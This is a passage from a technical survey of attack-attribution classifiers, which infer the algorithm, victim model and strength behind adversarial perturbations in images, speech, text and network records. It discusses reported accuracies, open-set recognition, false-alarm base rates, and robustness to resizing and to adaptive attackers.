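The third output also receives the network's scores for each algorithm, because the value it predicts is ε for FGSM and PGD but κ for C&W. With five algorithms and eight victim models, this design needs 14 outputs instead of 800.

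The tasks have losses on very different scales, so simply adding them up would let one dominate. Guo and colleagues minimise

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/σ₂² + L₃/σ₃² + log σ₁ + log σ₂ + log σ₃

Here L₁ is the squared error of the predicted setting, L₂ and L₃ are the cross-entropy losses for the algorithm and victim model, and the network learns the three σ values during training. A larger σ gives its task less weight, and the logarithm keeps σ from growing without limit. For example, if the squared error stays around 46, the loss is minimized at σ₁² = 46, which gives that task a weight of 1/92. In a ResNet50-based version of the network, this weighting raised accuracy in identifying the victim model from 70.82% to 95.98% and reduced the RMSE of the predicted setting from 8.7 to 7.9.

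The next table compares the full network with three separate networks of the same type, one per task, on ImageNet.

| Task | Separate networks | Multi-task network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, accuracy | 98.68% | 99.78% |
| Victim model, accuracy | 94.72% | 97.84% |
| Setting, RMSE | 7.33 | 6.79 |

The RMSE combines errors in two different quantities, ε in units of 1/255 and κ unscaled. Always guessing the average setting for the known algorithm would give an RMSE of about 50, so 6.79 is a good result over this range. Sharing the network accounts for little of the improvement, since a separate network already reached 7.33.

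Sharing a network between tasks helped more when the data included untouched images, which Guo and colleagues labelled with a setting of 0. Adding these images raised the RMSE to 11.23 for the separate network and 7.21 for the multi-task network.

But the range extends far beyond what most attackers would use. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tested bounds from 2/255 to 16/255, and describes even perturbations at 8/255 as perceptible on close inspection in a minority of cases. *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that ε = 0.3, or about 76/255, makes small pictures of clothing difficult for people to classify. Thirteen of Guo and colleagues' 20 bounds are larger than that. Eight exceed half the brightness range, which is enough for an attacker to erase the picture completely.

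An error of 6.79 brightness levels would be useless for the L∞ bounds in the 17-class dataset, which are 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Always guessing their average, 3.75, would give an RMSE of only 2.7. A network trained on small bounds might be much more precise, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

### Classes, a number or both

Guo and colleagues conclude that the setting should be estimated by regression because its values are continuous. Their results do not show that regression recovers ε more accurately than classification, because they compare the accuracy of a classifier that had to get the whole combined label right with separate scores for the multi-task network's three outputs.

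The tests with only FGSM and PGD allow a rough comparison between regression and classification. On ImageNet, the multi-task network's RMSE was about 6, and the bounds were 10 apart. If its errors followed a bell curve, rounding each prediction to the nearest bound would give the correct bound about 60% of the time. The combined-label classifier was right at least 83% of the time, even though it also had to identify the algorithm and the victim model. But the regression errors may not follow a bell curve. A few very large errors could produce an RMSE of 6 even if most predictions were accurate. Publishing the classifier's RMSE, or the share of regression estimates that round to the correct bound, would allow a direct comparison.

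Classes suit an investigator who expects attackers to use the default settings of attack software or copy the bounds common in research. They also show uncertainty more clearly. If an image is equally likely to have come from an attack at 2/255 or at 8/255, a classifier can give each bound a probability of 50%, whereas a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 5/255, which is probably wrong. Goebel and colleagues weight the bounds by their class probabilities, which gives the same average.

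Regression is better suited to attackers who choose unusual values, and it needs only one output however many values there are. Its main advantage should be that it can estimate values missing from the training data. Guo and colleagues did not test this, since their training and test images used the same 20 values. A fair test would be to train on bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels and evaluate on 3 and 6.

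Squared error also penalizes an estimate of 8 for a true bound of 4 no more than an estimate of 104 for a true bound of 100. Predicting log ε would fix this, because every doubling would then count equally. A combined system could choose the algorithm from a list, predict log ε for attacks that have a bound, and predict another setting, or none, for the rest.

A network can instead be trained to estimate the size of the perturbation, which can be measured for every attack, including C&W as well as FGSM and PGD. Villalba and colleagues did this for attacks on speaker identification systems. They drew the attack settings at random from continuous ranges and grouped the resulting attacks by signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the perturbation, in steps of 10 decibels. Each 10-decibel increase corresponds to a perturbation about 3.2 times smaller.

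At 30 decibels, the classifier chose the right step for 78.8% of attacks, and nearly all its mistakes were one step away. For the faintest attacks, at 60 decibels, it was right only 26.9% of the time. It placed half of them in the 50-decibel class and classified 20.3% as unattacked recordings. The 60-decibel class was also small, because few attacks that faint had succeeded.

A measure of perturbation size can be continuous rather than divided into classes. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a network that estimates the direction in which an image would become more like ordinary clean images. The length of that direction vector, called the score norm, tends to be small for clean images. In a batch of CIFAR-10 photographs attacked with PGD, it rose steadily as the bound increased from 0 to 8/255. Sun and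 colleagues use the score norm to decide how much noise to add when cleaning each image, and do not convert it into an estimate of ε. Such an estimate would have to account for unusual clean photographs, which can also have a high score norm.

Even an exact measurement of a perturbation's size gives the attacker's limit only if the attack used all of it. For linear models, an observed attack also doesn't uniquely determine the attacker's limits. Choi and colleagues proved that, whatever the attacker's knowledge and aim, some set of limits would explain the attack. They also tried to recover the limits, scoring 1 for an exact answer and 0 for no improvement on the defender's initial guess. With linear models and artificial data, the score fell from 1.00 for two inputs to 0.07 for 16.

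With quadratic models, the score stayed at 0.99 or above. A quadratic model's gradient varies between inputs, so each attack by the same person adds different information about their limits. Scores were much lower on real data, at 0.19 to 0.49 on handwritten digits and below zero on breast-cancer records. The gradients of image classifiers also vary between images, so a defender with several pictures from one attacker could try to estimate a single ε from all of them.

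## How accuracy varies across attacks and kinds of data

When labels leave out ε, a dataset can cover more attacks without needing a separate class for each attack at each ε. *PRAT*, by Ambati and colleagues, covers 13 attacks this way, while Nicholson and Emanuele's 17 classes cover four. Ambati's 2022 master's thesis, *Reverse Engineering of Adversarial Samples by Leveraging Patterns left by the Attacker*, had already presented the dataset and the method.

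The attacks fall into three families:

| Family | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, NewtonFool, C&W |
| Decision-based | Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian blur, contrast reduction, Boundary attack |
| Universal | UAP, UAN |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is FGSM repeated in small steps. NewtonFool uses small gradient steps to lower the victim model's confidence in the correct label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it toward the original in random steps, keeping the label wrong. UAP and UAN each compute a single perturbation that works on many photographs. The other four attacks are ordinary image damage that happens to change the model's answer. Noise and blur use no gradients, and the paper's text classes them as decision-based, although one of its tables lists them as gradient-based.

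Each attack ran against three victim models, a ResNet50, a DenseNet121 and an InceptionV3. The dataset has 4,000 training images and 800 test images for every pair of attack and model, which makes 187,200 images in all. The training and test images come from separate sets of ImageNet photographs. The bound varied from 1 to 16 for L∞ attacks and from 1 to 10 for L2 attacks, so the classifier had to recognise each attack at many perturbation sizes.

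### Combining convolution and attention

Like REDRL, the system reconstructs a clean image and subtracts it from the attacked one. The part that estimates the perturbation, which Ambati and colleagues call a signature extractor, has two streams. Convolutional filters compare neighbouring pixels, which suits fine texture. Attention, the main operation in transformer networks, combines information from distant parts of the image. The system works as follows:

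1. Cut the attacked image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and convert each patch into a list of 768 numbers. Separately, a convolutional layer computes 64 numbers for each pixel.
2. Pass both sets of numbers through five modules. Each module updates the patches by attention and the pixels by convolution, then arranges the patch information in a grid and merges it into the pixel stream.
3. Convert the final pixel stream into a colour image, the reconstruction x̂.
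4. Subtract x̂ from the attacked image to get the estimated perturbation δ̂.
5. Give both δ̂ and the attacked image to a DenseNet121, which chooses the attack.

The extractor first trains alone on pairs of clean and attacked images, then together with the attack classifier. The table compares the full system with reduced versions and with ordinary image classifiers trained on the attacked images. ViT-B/32 is a transformer that splits images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

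| System | Attack, 13 classes | Family, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 54.61% | 72.34% |
| ResNet50 | 68.27% | 80.11% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.20% | 84.21% |
| Extractor with attention only | 73.61% | – |
| Extractor with convolution only | 78.66% | – |
| δ̂ without the attacked image | 78.87% | – |
| Full system | 80.14% | 84.72% |

The extractor raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points over DenseNet121 alone, and convolution by itself provides 5.5 of them. The contribution of attention is less certain. Accuracy varied between 79.20% and 80.14% with one to nine modules, without a clear trend, and Ambati and colleagues report no repeated runs. In Nicholson and Emanuele's JPEG experiments, repeated runs had standard deviations of about 1 percentage point.

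Fine detail seems to affect accuracy a great deal. Halving the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels raised the plain transformer's accuracy from 54.61% to 63.91%. Results for the two reduced extractors also suggest that detail matters. Their reconstructions had almost the same average quality, with peak signal-to-noise ratios of 31.53 decibels for attention and 31.49 for convolution, but accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with the convolutional one. Evidently, it matters which errors remain in a reconstruction, as well as how large they are in total.

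The extractor also had to learn what to remove. Ambati and colleagues got 67.55% accuracy with a Wiener filter, a classical noise-removal method, which was lower than DenseNet121 achieved on unprocessed images.

The full system's ratio of 31.55 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 6.7 brightness levels per value. That error is more than three times the size of an FGSM perturbation at ε = 2 but less than half the size of one at ε = 16, which helps explain why accuracy on FGSM rose from 74.9% to 94.5% between those bounds.

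The full system was barely better than DenseNet121 at identifying the attack family, with a difference of 0.51 percentage points, or about 160 of the 31,200 test images. The baseline for this task is also high, because six of the 13 attacks are gradient-based and a classifier that always chose that family would be right 46% of the time.

A separate classifier for families may not be worth training. An investigator could instead use the 13-class system and look up the family of the attack it predicts. The family would still be right when the system confused two attacks within it, such as by labeling a DeepFool image C&W. If as few as 23% of the system's mistakes were of this kind, the lookup would match the separate classifier's accuracy of 84.72%.

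### Which attacks look alike

Most of the confusion was between DeepFool, NewtonFool and C&W, because all three use gradients to make very small changes tailored to one image. The system recognised universal perturbations more easily, since the same pattern recurs across photographs. It recognised noise, blur and contrast reduction almost perfectly. The Boundary attack was harder to recognise, perhaps because its random path leaves a less regular pattern.

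The easy classes raise the average considerably. If the system recognised all four kinds of image damage perfectly, its accuracy on the other nine attacks would average about 71%. If it also recognised both universal attacks perfectly, its accuracy on the remaining seven would average 63%. These figures follow from the overall accuracy and the equal class sizes.

In *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at where such differences come from. They compared attacks that use the victim model's gradients, its scores or only its labels. Each comparison used only photographs on which every attack succeeded, so all the classes came from the same photographs.

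Under the L2 norm, they compared C&W with the Boundary attack and with ZOO, which imitates C&W without access to gradients. ZOO estimates the slope for one value at a time by querying the model just above and just below it:

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ changes only the i-th value of the image. ZOO then updates a few values at a time, so its perturbations are scattered bright dots. C&W concentrates its changes on the object in the picture. In one photograph of a horse, 96.40% of C&W's perturbation lay inside a box around the animal, compared with 79.51% for the Boundary attack and 69.25% for ZOO. The same tendency appeared across 50 photographs.

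Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration of C&W's perturbations to its use of exact gradients and the original photograph as a starting point. To test this, they modified C&W in two ways, one version using estimated gradients and the other starting from misclassified random noise. Both versions produced less concentrated perturbations, and a classifier told them and the original C&W apart with 96.03% accuracy. In another test, a classifier distinguished ZOO from the estimated-gradient version of C&W with 97.62% accuracy, although the two differ mainly in whether they update a few values at a time or all at once.

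The pictures support the explanation better than the accuracies do, because estimating the gradients also made C&W's perturbations larger, and the classifier could have relied on their size instead of their position. Some of the tests were also small, with 756 images in the three-version comparison.

Under the L∞ norm, PGD and HopSkipJump differed most clearly in the distribution of their perturbation values. PGD's fixed steps appear as separate bars in a histogram. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's labels, takes steps of varying length, so its histogram is closer to a bell curve. It also placed 60.38% of its largest changes on the object, compared with 50.37% for PGD, so access to exact gradients does not always produce a more concentrated perturbation.

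Wang and colleagues also repeated their comparisons with AutoAttack as the gradient-based attack. Accuracy at naming the family was 97.40% when the other attacks were Square and HopSkipJump under the L∞ norm, and 83.40% when they were ZOO and the Boundary attack under the L2 norm. AutoAttack falls back on Square when its other attacks fail, so it spans more than one family and is not strictly gradient-based.

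### Speech

In audio, the perturbation is a faint noise added to a recording, and the same norms apply to the sound samples. Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, attacked a network that identifies celebrities by voice. They kept only the successful attacks and trained a classifier on the attacked recordings, without estimating the perturbation first. Its overall accuracy on eight classes was 86.48%, against 12.5% for random guessing. The L0 norm in the table is the number of values the attack changes.

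| Attack | Norm | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | L0 | 99.1% |
| C&W | L2 | 84.2% |
| C&W | L∞ | 96.0% |
| FGSM | L2 | 94.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | L2 | 85.9% |
| PGD | L1 | 91.7% |
| PGD | L2 | 42.1% |
| PGD | L∞ | 80.3% |

The main problem was telling PGD under the L2 norm from PGD under the L1 norm. This may be because some software divides the gradient by its L1 norm in the L1 attack and by its L2 norm in the L2 attack, so both steps point in the same direction and differ only in length.

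A second classifier, ECAPA-TDNN, recognised more of the L2 attacks (54.0%) but fewer of the L1 attacks (74.4%). Its average accuracy over the two classes was slightly lower, so it had mostly just labelled more of the doubtful cases as L2. Souri and colleagues' results for DeepFool and C&W show a similar trade-off.

The two classes being confused are versions of one algorithm, and an investigator may not need to tell them apart. If all the mistakes on these classes were mix-ups between the two, merging them would raise overall accuracy to about 92%.

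Joshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to name the victim model from four options, and it was right 72.28% of the time. It recognised 92.0% of attacks on an ECAPA-TDNN victim. The other three victims were all variants of ResNet34, and accuracy on two of them was below 60%, apparently because similar architectures lead to similar perturbations.

### Text

Text attacks replace words or characters, so they have no brightness levels to measure and usually no ε. They limit their changes in other ways, such as capping the share of words they replace or requiring the new sentence to stay close in meaning to the original. The defender also cannot estimate the perturbation by subtracting one sentence from another.

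*Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022) gives three attacks on the film review "the acting is amateurish", which a sentiment classifier correctly labels negative. The attacks change the last word to "amateirish", "aateurish" and "enthusiastic", and each makes the classifier label the review positive. But "enthusiastic" also changes the review's meaning, so positive is now the correct label and the classifier has made no mistake.

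This is common in the dataset. For *TCAB*, a later paper on the same collection of 1.5 million attacks, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked people to read samples of the attacked texts. The original label still applied to about 81% of the texts for abuse detection but only about 51% for sentiment analysis. Some classes therefore contain many texts whose meaning changed, alongside true adversarial examples.

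The collection covers 12 attacks from two software packages, run against three language models on six datasets. Asthana and colleagues merged two of the attacks, which are both versions of TextBugger, and added untouched text as another class. This gives 12 classes, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. All attacked versions of a text are in the same set, either training or test.

To make up for the missing perturbation, the attack classifier used four kinds of information:

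- A numerical representation of the text from BERT, a language model.
- Surface properties, such as unusual characters and odd capitalisation.
- How probable each word is in its context, according to other language models.
- The victim model's response, including its internal activations and gradients.

Accuracy averaged 66.7% over 18 combinations of dataset and victim model. BERT alone averaged 59.7% over the same combinations, so the additional information helped. With the same tree-based classifier, accuracy varied widely between datasets, from 49.1% for Wikipedia comments attacked through BERT to 80.4% for tweets about climate change attacked through RoBERTa.

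Xie and colleagues found that attacks on whole words were generally easier to identify than attacks on characters, because a language model can detect unlikely words. VIPER was an exception because it replaces letters with visually similar symbols, which are easy to detect from their character codes even when a reader hardly notices them. The classifier often confused two other attacks, Genetic and HotFlip.

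### Network traffic

The highest accuracy on data other than images came from network security. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) studied systems that search network traffic for intrusions. These systems take a table of connection records as input, and an adversarial attack changes the numbers in a malicious record so that it looks normal.

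The attack classifier was LightGBM, a set of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It told eight attacks apart with 97% accuracy, counting C&W under the L2 and L∞ norms as two attacks. It recognised FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO almost perfectly. It was least accurate on HopSkipJump, JSMA (which changes a few of the most influential values) and the two C&W attacks, but still recognised at least 93% of the records for each.

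DeepFool was among the hardest attacks to identify in Ambati and colleagues' images but one of the easiest here, so an attack that seeks a small perturbation can be easy to identify in some kinds of data.

The records may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Alatawi rescaled every value to between 0 and 1 and applied the attacks to the rescaled numbers, without checking that real traffic could produce the altered values. For example, FGSM might turn a count of 3 packets into 3.7. A decision tree can easily use such impossible values for this task, but an attacker sending real packets could not produce them.

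Every adversarial attack has exactly 25,653 test records, although some fooled the intrusion detectors far more often than others, so the data probably include failed attacks. That number is one ninth of the malicious records in the test set, which suggests that each adversarial attack was applied to a separate share of the records. If the records were divided in some order rather than at random, one adversarial attack might have received more password attacks and another more port scans, and the type of traffic would help reveal the label.

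*ReLATE+* (2025), a system for time-series data, sorts attacks into two groups rather than naming each one. One group contains FGSM and its iterative variants, and the other contains attacks such as DeepFool and the Boundary attack. The system then chooses a model that should cope well with the group the attack belongs to, so it may not need the attack's exact name.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses only detection, for models that process both images and text. The method measures how well an image matches a fixed list of general descriptions, and how much the matches change when the image is slightly altered. A small network then classifies the image as clean or attacked. The tests included PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. The same measurements could in principle serve as input to an attack classifier.

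### Comparing the studies

The table brings together the main results. Chance is the accuracy of guessing among equally common classes.

| Study | Data | Classes | Chance | Input | ε in the label? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele | Images | 17 | 5.9% | True δ; JPEG estimate | Yes | 99.4%; 85.05% |
| Dotter and colleagues | Images, L2 attacks | 3 | 33% | Attacked image | No | 70–78% |
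| Goebel and colleagues | Images | 13 | 7.7% | Attacked image or features computed from it | For FGSM | 92.8% |
| Souri and colleagues | Images, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 16.7% | Attacked image and estimate | No | 94.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Images, ImageNet | 300 | 0.33% | Attacked image | Yes, or κ for C&W | 61.22% |
| Ambati and colleagues | Images | 13 | 7.7% | Attacked image and estimate | No | 80.14% |
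| Wang and colleagues | Images, families | 3 | 33% | Attacked image | No | 83.40% (L2); 97.40% (L∞) |
| Joshi and colleagues | Speech | 8 | 12.5% | Attacked recording | No | 86.48% |
| Asthana and colleagues | Text | 12 | 8.3% | Attacked text and victim model's response | No ε | 66.7% |
| Alatawi | Network records | 8 | 12.5% | Attacked record | No | 97% |

These rows do not form a ranking of methods. Adjusting for chance would account for the number of classes but not for how similar they are. The studies by Goebel and colleagues and by Ambati and colleagues both use 13 classes, but the first covers only FGSM, PGD and untouched images, with the attacks divided by setting and victim model. Merging the two PGD classes that are confused with each other in the speech study could raise its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points without improving the classifier.

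The inputs differ just as much. A defender normally cannot obtain the true perturbation used to get the 99.4% result, and the text classifier needs access to the victim model. Attack strength matters too. Guo and colleagues used bounds of up to 200/255, compared with 8/255 in the 17-class dataset. The studies also differ in whether they included failed attacks and whether their training data came from one victim model or several.

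Comparisons within a study are more informative because the attacked inputs stay the same. Ambati and colleagues' test against DenseNet121 shows that their extractor helps on their dataset, but they did not compare it with REDRL, which Souri and colleagues had published two years earlier. Training both on the same images would show whether the newer extractor is better.

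## Testing the classifier on new attacks, new models and clean images

The accuracies compared above come from closed-set tests, in which every attack in the test data also appeared in training. The victim models were usually the same too, and few tests included clean images. In a real investigation, the attack or the victim model may be new, or the image may be clean, and a high closed-set accuracy does not show how well a classifier performs in those cases.

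### A different victim model

Gradient-based attacks compute δ from the victim model's weights, so the same algorithm produces different perturbations on different models. From these differences, Guo and colleagues identified with 97.84% accuracy which of five victim models an attack had targeted. A classifier trained on a single victim, such as a ResNet50, might therefore fail to recognise PGD on other models.

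Ambati and colleagues used the PRAT dataset to test a classifier on attacks against a new model. The classifier, trained only on attacks against a ResNet50, scored 75.41% on attacks against that model and 69.76% on attacks against InceptionV3. It made almost a quarter more mistakes on InceptionV3 but kept most of its accuracy. Both models are convolutional networks that classify ImageNet photographs. A transformer or an adversarially trained network might change the perturbations more.

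The choice of new model affects how hard the test is. When Guo and colleagues classified ImageNet attacks by algorithm and victim model together, they recognised at least 99% of the FGSM attacks on four of the models but only 92.50% of those on VGG19. They attribute the lower figure to VGG19's similarity to VGG16, which was also one of the victim models. A classifier trained on attacks against VGG16 would probably do well on VGG19, but that would be little evidence that it works on other architectures.

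The model the attacker used to compute the perturbation also matters. Alatawi tried adversarial records on 15 intrusion detectors, but computed all the records on a single surrogate network. The 97% accuracy at naming attacks therefore applies only to perturbations computed on that network.

### An attack missing from the training data

The 17-class classifier cannot answer "none of these". Its last layer produces a raw score zᵢ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

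pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, so some known attack always gets the highest probability. If a classifier with three classes gives FGSM, PGD and Square scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Even if the low scores meant that the image resembled no known attack, the probabilities would not show it.

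Answering "unknown" whenever the highest probability is below some threshold is a simple remedy, but it can fail because ordinary training does not stop a network from being very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

Open-set recognition is classification that allows for unknown classes. As a starting point, Nicholson and Emanuele suggest the entropic loss, which Dhamija, Günther and Boult proposed in 2018. The network trains on known attacks with the usual cross-entropy loss, and also on examples that belong to none of its classes. For these the loss is

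−(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where C is the number of classes. This is lowest when all classes have the same probability. With 17 classes, the loss is 2.83 if each has a probability of 5.9%, and 4.78 if one has 90% and the others share the rest equally. The network learns to spread its probability when an input is unfamiliar, and a threshold can then catch the input.

The derivation assumes that the network has a fully connected layer without a bias term (a constant added to each output) just before the final layer. A standard ResNet has no such layer, but Nicholson and Emanuele point out that one can simply be added. They did not test the method.

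The main weakness of training the classifier to reject unknown attacks is that it needs training examples to represent them. Clean photographs and a few spare attacks could serve, but the network may learn to reject only inputs that resemble them. A fair test would therefore use different spare attacks from those in training. It should report both how many unknown attacks the classifier rejects and how many known ones it still names, since a classifier that always abstained would reject every unknown attack.

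Ambati and colleagues set an easier task, assigning attacks missing from training to the right family. With three families to choose from, PRAT was correct 57.2% of the time, compared with 84.72% when all the attacks had appeared in training. Random guessing would score 33%, but that may be too low a baseline, because always answering "gradient-based" would score 50% if half the unseen examples came from gradient-based attacks.

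The correct family for an attack also depends on how researchers group attacks. Ambati and colleagues put DeepFool with FGSM and PGD because all three use gradients, while *ReLATE+* groups DeepFool with the Boundary attack. If DeepFool were the unseen attack, the same answer could count as right in one study and wrong in the other.

Detecting an unseen attack can be much easier than naming it, at least when the attack resembles one seen in training. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector that was trained only on FGSM and averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, most of them FGSM variants. On TIPIM, a less similar attack, the detector's macro-F1 score was 84.39%. This score accounts for both false alarms and misses and gives each class equal weight.

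Moayeri and Feizi used a more varied set of attacks. They trained a detector on seven kinds, with 20 examples of each, and tested it on the eighth. Accuracy averaged 71.1% across the held-out attacks, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was highest, at 80.1%, for LPA, which limits how different an image looks instead of how much its pixels change. It was lowest, at 51.1%, for C&W, which the detector could barely detect without training on it.

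Some detectors avoid the problem by not training on attacks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes one that needs no labelled adversarial examples. If such a detector works, it will forward attacks to the attack classifier that the classifier has no label for, which makes the classifier's ability to abstain more important.

*Position* (2024) argues that defenders should plan for attacks they have not covered and be able to adapt quickly when they learn of one. For an attack classifier, this means adding a class and retraining. Moayeri and Feizi reduced the computation needed for retraining by keeping a large pre-trained network fixed and fitting only a linear layer on top. With eight types of attack, accuracy was 27.1% when they trained on five examples of each and 58.1% with 100, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A defender who has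 only a few examples of a new attack can therefore expect unreliable labels.

### Clean images that a detector has flagged

Adversarial examples are probably rare among the images most systems receive, which can make even an excellent attack classifier useless. Suppose a website receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial. A detector catches 95% of the adversarial images, wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and sends everything it flags to a closed-set attack classifier that names 99.4% of attacks correctly.

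| Stage | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the website | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 |
| Labelled with an attack | 95 | 9,999 |
| Labelled correctly | 94 | 0 |

Fewer than 1% of the labels are correct. Nearly all the errors come from clean images that should not have reached the attack classifier, so a perfect classifier would add only one more correct label.

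Alatawi warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than another. Here, a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 99.99% of the images. Precision, the share of flagged images that are attacked, is more informative. The next table shows how precision depends on the detector's false-alarm rate, assuming the detector still catches 95 attacked images.

| False-alarm rate | Clean images flagged | Precision |
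|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Precision is much higher for an investigator who starts from suspicious incidents. If half of 1,000 suspicious images are adversarial examples, the original detector forwards 475 attacked images and 5 clean ones, for a precision of 99%. However, clean images that look suspicious may cause more false alarms.

Guo and colleagues dealt with false alarms by adding "clean" to the possible answers for both the algorithm and the victim model. On ImageNet, their multi-task network then identified the algorithm with 99.81% accuracy and the victim model with 96.41%. Adding clean images hardly affected how well it recognised the algorithm.

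The benefit in the website example depends on how many of their test images were clean, which they do not report. Suppose a quarter were clean and every mistake in identifying the algorithm was a clean image labelled as an attack. The network would then mislabel 0.76% of clean images, or about 76 of the 9,999 in the example. If it also recognised all 95 attacked images as attacks, precision would rise from 0.9% to 56%.

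This estimate is probably too optimistic. The FGSM and PGD attacks in the test had bounds of at least 10/255, which makes them easier to distinguish from clean images than attacks at 1/255. The 9,999 flagged images are also atypical, because something about them made the detector misclassify them as attacks. Training the "clean" class on a detector's false alarms would prepare the classifier better.

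Without a "clean" class, the 17-class classifier would probably assign clean photographs to some attack labels more often than others. A JPEG-based estimate of the perturbation in a clean photograph contains only the detail lost in compression, and the estimate for a PGD attack at an L2 bound of 0.25 contains little more. The classifier might therefore label many clean photographs as faint L2 attacks, and an investigator should be especially wary of those labels.

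### Resized and recompressed images

Websites often resize and compress uploaded images. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of small changes that protect images from misuse, distinguishes three levels of testing: whether the changes survive only a fixed processing pipeline, routine operations such as compression and resizing, or deliberate attempts to defeat them. Attack classifiers can be tested at the same levels. Nicholson and Emanuele tested at the first level and report no results for images resized or compressed after the attack.

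Their best estimates of δ come from compressing the attacked image with JPEG and keeping what the compression removes. If a website has already compressed the image at the same quality, compressing it again removes almost nothing. With a step of 20, for example, JPEG rounds a wave pattern's strength from 7 to 0, which normally leaves 7 in the estimate. If the website has already rounded the strength to 0, the estimate is 0. The same happens to every pattern, apart from small errors when the software rounds pixel values. An investigator would therefore get an almost blank estimate even if enough of the attack survived to fool the victim model.

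A different quality setting would avoid the blank estimate, but the mismatch between the two sets of steps would then contribute to the estimate. Cropping would have a similar effect, because the 8-by-8 blocks would no longer line up.

Resizing changes the patterns that distinguish the algorithms. Suppose a website halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. The table compares how this affects an FGSM perturbation with random, independent signs and the vertical stripes that the Square attack starts with.

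| Property of δ | Both attacks before resizing | FGSM after resizing | Square's stripes after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values at ±ε | 100% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Values at ±ε/2 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Values at zero | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Root-mean-square change | ε | 0.5ε | 0.71ε |

After resizing, an FGSM perturbation no longer has nearly all its values at the bound, which was its clearest feature. Its typical change is also half as large, so an attack at 8/255 could look like one at 4/255. In real perturbations, neighbouring signs are partly correlated, so the reduction would be smaller.

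The two attacks still look different after resizing, so a classifier could learn to tell them apart if its training data included resized images. A good test would apply several common combinations of resizing and compression, keep the images that still fool the victim model, and report the classifier's accuracy for each combination.

### Attackers who disguise their method

An attacker who knows about the attack classifier may try to mislead it. Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge that they did not test such adaptive attacks. The classifier is a neural network, so small changes to its input can presumably fool it too. The sensitivity to faint patterns that makes it good at recognising attacks may also make it easy to mislead.

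In the closest experiment, Moayeri and Feizi tested their detector against a simulated attacker who knows both the victim model and the detector, and who uses PGD to raise the losses of both at once. The detector caught 39.25% of the attacked images. Its accuracy before the adaptive attack was 73.21%, but that figure also counts clean images, so the two are not directly comparable.

Training the detector on such attacks raised the share it caught to 71.70%, and its ordinary accuracy rose slightly, to 73.55%. The procedure took about 15 minutes and needed only 25 examples of each original attack. However, both the training and the test used PGD, so another search method might find weaknesses that PGD missed. The experiment also did not cover the part of the system that names attacks.

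Even a study that includes adaptive attacks can overestimate a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose creators had tried to test them against such attacks. No single strategy would have been enough to defeat all 13.

Identifying the generator behind a synthetic image is a similar problem, and the tests used there are a useful example. *SPRINT* (2025) considers attackers who have direct access to the identification system, who train their own imitation of it, or who apply only general image changes. It counts an attack as successful only if the system labelled the image correctly before the attack.

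### Does fooling the classifier cost the attacker anything?

*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes PROTECTOR, a system that first classifies the type of perturbation, such as L1, L2 or L∞, and then passes the input to an image classifier trained to resist that type. The attacker has to fool the whole system with one perturbation. A perturbation that is typical of its type will reach the image classifier trained to resist it, while one that disguises its type has less freedom to fool the image classifier that receives it. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that this trade-off exists.

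In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences by more than 5% against a combination of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. This is evidence that the system as a whole gives better answers, but it does not show how often the type label stays correct when an attacker targets it.

The argument also depends on the different types being distinguishable, and this is not always the case. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analyse an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one reliable value, which in the simplest case always equals the label, and many noisy values whose average leans slightly toward it. Suppose there are 10,000 noisy values, with an average of +0.02 or −0.02:

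| Input | Reliable value | Average of the noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1, no attack | +1 | +0.02 |
| Label −1, no attack | −1 | −0.02 |
| Label +1, after an L∞ attack that lowers each noisy value by 0.04 | +1 | −0.02 |
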